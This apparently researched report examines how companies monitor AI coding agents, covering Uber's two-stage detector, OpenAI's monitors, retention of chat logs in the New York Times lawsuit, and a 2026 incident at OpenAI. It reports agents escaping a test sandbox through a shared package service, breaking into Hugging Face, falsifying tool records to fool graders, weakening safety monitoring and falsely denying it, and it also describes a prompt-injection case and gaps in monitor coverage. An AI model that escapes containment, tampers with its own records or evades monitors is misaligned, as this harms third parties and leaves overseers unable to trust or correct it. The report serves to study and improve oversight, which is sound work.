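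The system's sensor is a small program on the laptop. Once an hour, it reads the files in which three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) store their sessions. It reconstructs each session from scattered entries, which contain the employee's prompts, the agent's written reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It also records the laptop's software packages and the outside tools the agent can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It sends everything to Uber's central systems. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds. After more than ten months, the system had reached over 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 sessions a day.

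Uber's telemetry therefore begins as a local log and has the same gaps. The sensor cannot recover a session that the coding tool never saved, and it will upload a false entry if someone altered the file before the hourly reading. It would also miss an agent running on a server, because Uber deployed it on MacBooks, and an agent running in any coding tool other than the three it reads.

Because the sensor copies transcripts hourly, someone can delete a transcript before it is copied. If they delete it ten minutes after the session starts, the chance that the sensor has already copied any of it is 10/60, or about 17%. If nobody interferes, the schedule delays copying by up to an hour, or longer if the laptop is asleep or offline.

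Li and colleagues considered using a gateway between the agent and its model and tools instead, but decided against it because it would have required changes to the coding tools, could not handle streamed responses, and would have missed context such as the installed packages. Uber got a fuller record but gave up a gateway's stronger protection against tampering.

### Two stages of detection

Analyzing every session in depth would be expensive, so the detector works in two stages. First, a language model quickly checks each session for warning signs, such as requests involving passwords, changes to permissions, or text that resembles planted instructions. It closes clearly harmless sessions and passes doubtful ones to a reasoning model, which investigates further. The reasoning model can read the source code of the tool the agent used, look up known attacks and check Uber's security policies.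 Suspicious sessions then go to human analysts.

In one simulated attack, a malicious email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. An employee's coding agent read the ticket, followed the instructions and sent login credentials to an outside server. The system flagged the hidden instructions, the access to the credentials and the outgoing transfer, and linked them as parts of one attack.

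Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. Uber's system detected 28 of the 42 attacks, or 67%, and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. The best of three competing detectors found 17 attacks and wrongly flagged 34 harmless tasks. Uber's system caught all five attempts to bypass security controls but only one of five abuses of permissions, perhaps because an agent that misuses access it already has can look much like one doing its job.

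On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of planted instructions, the system detected all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. AgentDojo covers a narrower range of attacks, but it is a more independent test because the detector's developers did not design it. Both tests used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best models, so an updated detector might find more.

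The researchers then tried sending every task in their own benchmark straight to the second stage. This raised the share of attacks detected to about 80%, but produced two false alarms and cost 29% more. The first stage is supposed to pass on anything doubtful, but it had probably been closing some real attacks as harmless.

### Blocking leaked credentials at once

The most common real problem in Uber's daily use was leaked credentials. The system found hundreds that people had inadvertently shared outside the company's network. There were too many alerts for staff to review by hand, and by the time an alert appeared, the credential had often already left the network, so Uber could only replace it.

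Uber therefore added a separate check using hooks, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025. A hook is a small program that the coding tool runs at a set point and that can block the next step. Before the tool sends a prompt, Uber's hook searches the text for known credential formats and for strings that look random enough to be a key, and blocks the prompt if it finds one. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, it flagged 212 different suspected credentials, of which 206 were real. This is a precision of 97.2%, which doesn't account for any credentials the hook missed.

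This simple check works because credentials have a recognizable form. It cannot judge whether a command fits the employee's request, so Uber still needs the slower detector. Because the hook scans prompts, it may miss a credential that the agent finds in a file halfway through a task.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

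OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, across 13 evaluations, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that had only its actions and final outputs. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The answers alone helped the monitors less than the answers together with the reasoning behind them. Coding agents' summaries of their own work have a similar weakness.

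The March monitor caught agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an agent that had received hundreds of automated requests for the time began telling its supposed user to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. It had found no real cases of agents committing sabotage, scheming against their developers, or deliberately underperforming. The agents mostly seemed too eager to finish their tasks.

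The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, along with behavior nobody had reported. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because employees are most likely to notice clumsy misbehavior. An agent that hid its actions well might escape both the employees and the monitor. A monitor closely related to the agent could also share its blind spots or even choose not to report it. OpenAI ran several monitors, including older models, over each session to reduce that risk.

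### What changed later in 2026

By July, OpenAI had found that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that kept looking for ways around restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can automatically pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. The pause can prevent harm while someone investigates, but the user who decides whether to resume also wants the task finished.

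Coverage turned out to be a larger problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the July breach. It also describes the earlier monitoring as covering "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, a weaker claim than the 99.9% announced in March. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), outside researchers Rein and Kaufman examined how much agent activity OpenAI had been monitoring up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their coverage estimate as roughly 75% to 94%.

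These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the March figure covered only coding traffic and the outside estimate covered agent activity more broadly. But a reader who took 99.9% to mean nearly everything OpenAI's agents did would have been badly misled. The Medicare intrusion, for example, was discovered in a review of training and evaluation activity, not all of which OpenAI had been monitoring.

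OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes wider monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For its more powerful Astra model, OpenAI requires monitoring for all use with tools.

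The new monitoring also works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By late October, the system had four automated layers before the human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

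The detectors of internal activity may become more important if written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that monitoring written reasoning was becoming less effective. Uber's detector also relies partly on written reasoning, but Uber cannot inspect the internal activity of a model that runs on another company's servers, so it would need the provider to do that.

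A monitor also has to keep working when agents can change the systems around it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases, and that one agent had falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### How the two systems compare

| | Uber's system | OpenAI's monitoring from August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
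| Delay | Up to an hour before upload, then analysis and human review | Aim of 30 minutes from a concern to an alert; for the most serious alerts, up to 30 minutes more before a pause |
| Coverage | Saved sessions from three coding tools on company MacBooks | Training and evaluations with tools for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above; all use of Astra with tools |
| False alarms | 49% of the alerts that analysts reviewed | No rate in the August announcement |
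| Cost | $0.024 per benchmark task | Roughly 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors |
| Employees' privacy | Security staff only; 13 months' retention | No retention period or access rules in the August announcement |

The delays are short compared with the eight weeks it took OpenAI to discover the Medicare intrusion, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour. For this reason, neither company relies on alerts alone. Uber's hook blocks a prompt immediately, and OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session without waiting for a person. OpenAI wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

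The costs are harder to compare. If checking one of Uber's sessions costs the same as checking one of its benchmark tasks, 2.4 cents, then checking 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240, or about $88,000 a year. The 2.4 cents would add 20% only if running the agent cost 12 cents, and a long coding session can easily cost more. OpenAI's monitoring probably costs more relative to running the agent, partly because it checks every token and sends concerns to models that use a lot of computing power.

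The 20% figure applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing that is, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost. A spokesperson told The Register that the company will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### False alarms at scale

A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions can still produce mostly false alarms. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would raise about ten false alarms daily. If one session in 10,000 is a real attack and the detector catches 67% of attacks, as Uber's did on its own benchmark, analysts would see about two real attacks and 30 false alarms every three days.

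The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are attacks, s is the share of attacks detected and f is the false-alarm rate on harmless sessions. With the numbers above, the result is about 6%. In Uber's benchmark, however, 14% of the tasks were attacks. The same detector, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, would be right about 99% of the time on that benchmark, purely because attacks were so much more common.

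A perfect score on 260 harmless tasks is therefore weak evidence that false alarms will be manageable. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean more than 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. The AgentDojo result, three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks, would scale to about 545 a day. Real sessions differ from both benchmarks, so neither figure is a forecast.

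Li and colleagues report that 34% of the alerts analysts reviewed were real problems, 17% were harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers, that the system had correctly recognized as attack-like, and 49% were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from complicated but innocent sessions, such as work on large collections of code.

That is far better than the 6% in the example, probably because leaked credentials are fairly common. For rarer attacks, the share of alerts that are real could be much lower. The analysts' results also cannot show how many attacks the system missed, since nobody reviews most of the sessions it closes.

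Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. When Uber's researchers skipped the first stage, the system detected more attacks but raised two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 77 false alarms. If each took an analyst 15 minutes, that would be more than 19 hours of work. Uber understandably chose a setting that keeps false alarms low, but with that setting the system missed a third of the attacks on Uber's benchmark.

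At OpenAI, a false alarm can also stop useful work. The first version of its monitor for long-running agents was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Accuracy is even more important for the most serious alerts, because the 30-minute rule means staff cannot leave them until the next morning. If most of these alerts are false, responders may start to dismiss them too quickly.

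### Employees' privacy

Uber's sensor collects everything an employee types to the agent, as well as what the agent does. Employees may type things they would not put in an email to a colleague, such as questions that reveal gaps in their knowledge. Uber's software tries to remove passwords and other secrets from the stored data. The company encrypts the data in transit and limits access to security staff who need it. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

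Even so, Uber keeps the data for 13 months, while Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. At 10,000 sessions a day, 13 months of records cover about four million sessions. Investigators could use them to trace an attack that went unnoticed for most of a year, but managers, lawyers or intruders could also use them. Uber's access rules protect employees only as long as the company follows them. Uploading only the records that a trigger selects would leave much less data to misuse.

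False alarms also affect privacy, because an analyst has to open the session to find out that it was harmless. Nearly half of the alerts Uber's analysts reviewed were false alarms. Under the system OpenAI described in March, a model read almost all coding sessions, but people reviewed only the more serious cases. Many employees would probably mind this less than having a colleague read everything. In August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs. An agent in these runs often works on a set task with no employee in the conversation, so monitoring them should reveal much less about OpenAI's staff.

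## Central chat logs in court

Companies that hold central records decide when to delete them and who may read them, but a court can override those decisions. In a 2025 copyright case about news articles, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and then made it give the publishers suing it 20 million conversations from its ordinary records. Very few of the people who wrote those conversations had anything to do with the dispute.

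The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of them for users. ChatGPT's logs are evidence for the second claim because they contain what the model wrote.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

A company facing a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting records that may be relevant, a step called a legal hold. The Times reminded OpenAI of this in January 2024. OpenAI answered that it could not reasonably keep every ChatGPT conversation indefinitely, and it continued to erase chats within 30 days of a user deleting them.

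In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. But she asked whether it could set aside or anonymize chats that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI did not commit to either. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy laws might require deletion.

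Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, explains her concern. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete those chats. The remaining chats would understate the copying. For illustration, suppose users delete 10% of chats, and copied articles appear in five of every 100,000 deleted chats but only one of every 100,000 retained ones. The true rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per 100,000. An estimate from a sample of retained chats would be about 1.0, which is 29% too low, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

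OpenAI (2025) objected in June that nobody had produced evidence of users hiding evidence this way. It already had tens of billions of retained conversations to sample, and it said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant. It also argued that full compliance would take a lot of engineering work and break its promises to users. OpenAI's best argument was that API customers, who call its models from their own software, including agents, cannot delete individual logs and so could not be hiding evidence in the way Wang feared. She still kept the API under the order.

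District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. That is plausible, but it was only an inference. Wang had asked for a comparison of deleted and retained chats to test it, but the result is blacked out in the publishers' public filings.

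The order did not cover every product. The table is based on *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), a statement by OpenAI's chief operating officer.

| Product | OpenAI's usual retention | Under the 2025 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Kept |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides; deleted chats go within 30 days | Kept |
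| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days | Exempt |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | Kept |
| API with zero data retention | None | Exempt |

Anthropic's retention periods for Claude Code are similar for commercial customers (30 days or no retention), but five years for consumers who let it use their data to improve its models. All of these periods are defaults, and a legal hold can extend any of them if the data still exists.

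OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them small news sites. Limiting a hold to named accounts protects other users' privacy much better, but it only works if the party requesting the hold already knows whom to suspect.

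In an October 2025 update, Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved chats, and that OpenAI would not give them to the Times or the court "at this time". A user in the United States who deleted a chat that summer therefore could not assume it was gone.

### Handing over 20 million conversations

The second dispute was about chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations bear on their claims, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

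OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that a conversation can still be private or confidential without names, contact details and identifying numbers, for example when the user discusses their finances or immigration status. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because the court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chat logs.

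Wang wanted the whole sample because both sides needed it. Chats containing copied articles support the publishers' claims, and the other chats bear on OpenAI's defense because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI proposed instead to classify the other chats automatically and disclose the categories without the text. The publishers would then have had to trust their opponent's classifier, although they could presumably have asked to check a small random sample of its classifications.

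Stein affirmed the orders on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). A district judge reviewing such orders asks only whether the magistrate judge made a clear error or misapplied the law, so the ruling does not mean that Stein would have made the same decision himself.

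By then OpenAI had produced a first version in December, using an AI tool to redact it. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation by Wang's count, and she called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

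### Where the case stands

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI spent two years telling the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it had the tools to do so. They also say it already held 78 million de-identified conversations, apparently most of the set that Wang ordered in March. And they say OpenAI kept deleting chats while the preservation order was in force, and therefore had to replace more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample, about 5% of the total. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

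The publishers' claim in the motion that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May order looks overstated. The agreement they signed in October 2025 refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created in response to the order. The disagreement is probably about how much those tables captured. Wang said in February 2026 that whether OpenAI had complied was still an open issue.

OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The sanctions request and the main question of whether OpenAI's copying was lawful both appear to be undecided. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary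 judgment, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial.

The allegation about searching also matters for users' privacy. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it could not preserve only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. If it could have, Wang might have ordered it to keep those few and let it delete the rest. Software would still have had to scan everyone's chats to find the relevant ones, but that intrudes on privacy less than storing all of them for a lawsuit.

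### Zero data retention

A court can only order a company to keep or produce what the company has. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it would not collect all this data. This criticism is a little unfair to a consumer chat service, whose users expect to find their old conversations, but it is stronger for business software, where the customer can keep its own records.

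Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider processes a customer's inputs and outputs without storing them. Lightcap states that OpenAI never logs the inputs or outputs of API customers with such an agreement, which is why the 2025 order did not affect these customers.

Zero retention makes incidents harder to investigate. Suppose a company's agent deletes a live database. The company insists it told the agent to work only on a test copy, and the provider doubts it. If the provider had kept its logs for 30 days, an investigator could compare the two sides' logs. With zero retention, only the company's log exists, and the company has an obvious interest in what that log contains. Rerunning the model won't settle the dispute either, because the investigator would need the original inputs and has only the company's word for them.

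OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by reviewing old activity, but a provider can't review activity it didn't store. It can still check requests as they pass through, but only for problems it knows about at the time.

Some evidence survives elsewhere, such as in the logs of the database or cloud service that the agent used. A provider could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each request and response instead of the text. An investigator could then use the fingerprints to check whether the customer's copy was genuine. This would only help if the customer had kept a copy, and some customers might not count storing fingerprints as zero retention.

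### Would local recorders avoid the problem?

Local records would have kept nearly all of the ChatGPT users' conversations out of the case. If each person's chats had been stored only on that person's device, the publishers would have had to find the devices and seek access to them one at a time. It would have been impractical to search 20 million people's devices in the hope of finding 1,200 relevant chats.

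Courts can still reach records that are stored locally. A party to a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records wherever they are, and a court can order it to preserve a particular laptop. Someone then has to locate the machine, copy its storage and document who handled it, as the plaintiffs did with the computer from the crashed Tesla. An employer with agents on 1,000 laptops has to repeat this for each one. The work is much easier if the IT department can collect the files remotely, but then the employer has many of the powers of a central custodian.

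Old records may already have been deleted by the time anyone acts. The Times sent OpenAI its reminder 27 days after filing its complaint. If the transcripts had been on laptops that delete them after 30 days, and the IT department had stopped the deletion the day the letter arrived, only three days of records from before the lawsuit would have survived. This loss could be lawful, because a company is generally free to delete records on a routine schedule until it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

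A legal hold is also awkward to apply to a ring buffer. The buffer discards records by age, but a hold covers them by relevance, which the recorder can't judge. The simplest response is to stop the recorder, but then it misses whatever the agent does next. Otherwise someone has to add storage or copy the records elsewhere before the buffer overwrites them. With the 31-working-day buffer in the earlier example, a monthly copy would normally be enough, but a burst of activity could overwrite most of the month's records before the copy is made. The copies also create a lasting archive, which the short loop was meant to prevent.

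US court rules make some allowance for this. They call for "reasonable steps" to preserve electronic records. Courts can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost data was unfavorable, only on a party that meant to keep the data from the other side. A company might escape punishment if its recorders kept overwriting data for a week while it identified the right machines, but the overwritten records would still be lost.

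A legal hold on local records often depends on the cooperation of the person whose conduct is in question. An employer can order its staff to keep their transcripts, but a Claude Code user can still delete them before anyone collects the laptop. The employee would take a serious legal risk by doing so, but punishing them would not restore the records.

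## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

AI agents, like people and companies, may tamper with records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Some of the agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI had extensive records of what the agents were doing but did not connect this activity with the break-in until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

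### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack flawed software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran these tests internally, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI states that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

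The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared a service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

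Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. From 11 to 13 July, they used leaked credentials and newly discovered flaws to break into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They ran their own code on the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Researchers from two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

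### How OpenAI found out

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, during training |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
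| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic crashes the package service, responders find that agents have gained administrator access. They take the service offline and begin repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
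| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |

The alert on 19 July concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own network, and responders at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing records.

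The alert also did not prevent serious damage to OpenAI's systems that day. It went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents took full control of a server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Failures to record, notice and escalate

OpenAI had a record of the attack in the agents' transcripts, and it could copy the message board once it knew where to look. Rebuilding the package service in early July cleared the first message board, but responders had already preserved the old service's storage. The records had gaps, but they were good enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

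OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way. Its coding-agent monitor did not cover these tests, so it never checked the transcripts in which agents openly discussed what they were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how open the agents were, but an attack is easier to catch after studying it. OpenAI had improved the monitor specifically to find the kinds of behavior seen in this incident when reviewing past runs.

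The failure to escalate was probably the most serious failure, because staff had seen warning signs on three occasions before the attack. They saw a message board in May and again in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it or understand its significance. Responders fixed the security flaws they had found, and the tests resumed two days after the compromise was discovered. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the warning signs could have led to an earlier response.

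Part of the problem may have been how staff classified the events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the July attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If responders saw the earlier compromise the same way, repairing the package service would have seemed sufficient. But the agents still had the same reasons to look for another way out, and found one within about a day.

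OpenAI is now writing rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who can stop a run. These rules matter as much as better detection, because the decision on 27 June let the run continue even though the alert was genuine and the responders had correctly identified its source. Under the rule OpenAI described in August, staff would have been expected to pause the run if the alert counted as severe enough to page them.

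Executives may also have known about the lack of monitoring and continued testing anyway, which would make it at least partly a choice. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the employees, executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

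### The evidence available to METR and Redwood

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received better evidence each time. During the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and the full board. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the second visit, it calculated that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

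For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the message board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of their transcripts. They would have missed this finding, one of their most important, if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries. Roughly 87% were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators estimate that the board carried just over 70,000 separate messages and files during the period they studied. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but apparently much less.

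To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They found it for 93 messages. For six others they could identify only the agent, and they could not trace the last one at all. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board, though with a sample of 100 the true figure could be from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how much activity had been lost when agents' environments were reset, was consistent with theirs. The test covered only posts to the board, so it is weaker evidence about agents' other actions.

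Each reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. The message board was stored separately and kept the agent's posts from the erased period, so the investigators could tell that part of the transcript was missing. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from these erased periods. Other transcripts ended early. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once for reasons the investigators never found.

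The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They found moments when an agent had seen the actual time and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 and, 20 steps later, that it is 10:10. The method puts the fifth step at 10:02:30. But if the first step took six minutes, the fifth happened after 10:06.

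The investigators tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times were often close together, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easier to estimate. Estimates like these are good enough for a history of the attack, but they cannot always establish which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified tool records before the agent whose method spread, but the investigators note that inaccurate times could explain this apparent order.

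### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them. This took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, compared with 2.4 cents per benchmark task for Uber's detector. The investigators wanted a detailed history of a complicated attack, which takes far more work than deciding whether to raise an alert.

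The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely on much of this without checking it themselves. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. The investigators' findings about specific events, which they could check against the transcripts, are therefore more reliable than their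 general impressions of what motivated the agents.

### Falsified tool records

Agents falsified their transcripts because they thought a grader would read them. Many had got their flags by cheating. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the grader would reject a flag unless the transcript showed that they had obtained it in the intended way. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks without falsifying anything or attacking Hugging Face.

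The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Some showed a result that the command had not produced, and some showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators expect the true number to be somewhat higher, since their search missed several cases they already knew about and more skillful falsification would be harder to find.

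The transcripts still contained much evidence of the tampering. They recorded the steps agents had to take to prepare it, and the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning. The agents did not seem interested in disguising that reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the grader would ignore it. A recorder that leaves out written reasoning, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, would have given the investigators less evidence.

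Many agents also wanted to erase evidence that they had already seen the flag. Some edited logs they could reach, but these were separate from the transcripts that OpenAI kept. The investigators found no case up to 13 July of an agent successfully changing an earlier transcript entry. They could not rule this out after that date, because agents went on to take over more of OpenAI's systems. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had enough control to alter it, but the investigators think significant changes were unlikely.

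### Can the two accounts be reconciled?

In its technical report, published the same day as the investigators' report, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The 96 cases show that the transcripts were not always accurate, although a reader could easily take OpenAI's statement to mean that they were.

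Neither account describes an agent successfully rewriting an earlier entry in the transcripts that OpenAI kept. Both conclude that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, with little sign that they wanted to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI's statement could also be true in a narrow sense. The grader in these tests never read the transcripts and the monitor was not running, so neither received a falsified record. OpenAI may instead have meant only that the logs were stored correctly. The system may have accurately saved what it received from the agents' tools, even though some of that was false. Under either reading, a monitor that relied on the same transcripts would also have received the false results, although it might have detected the agents preparing them.

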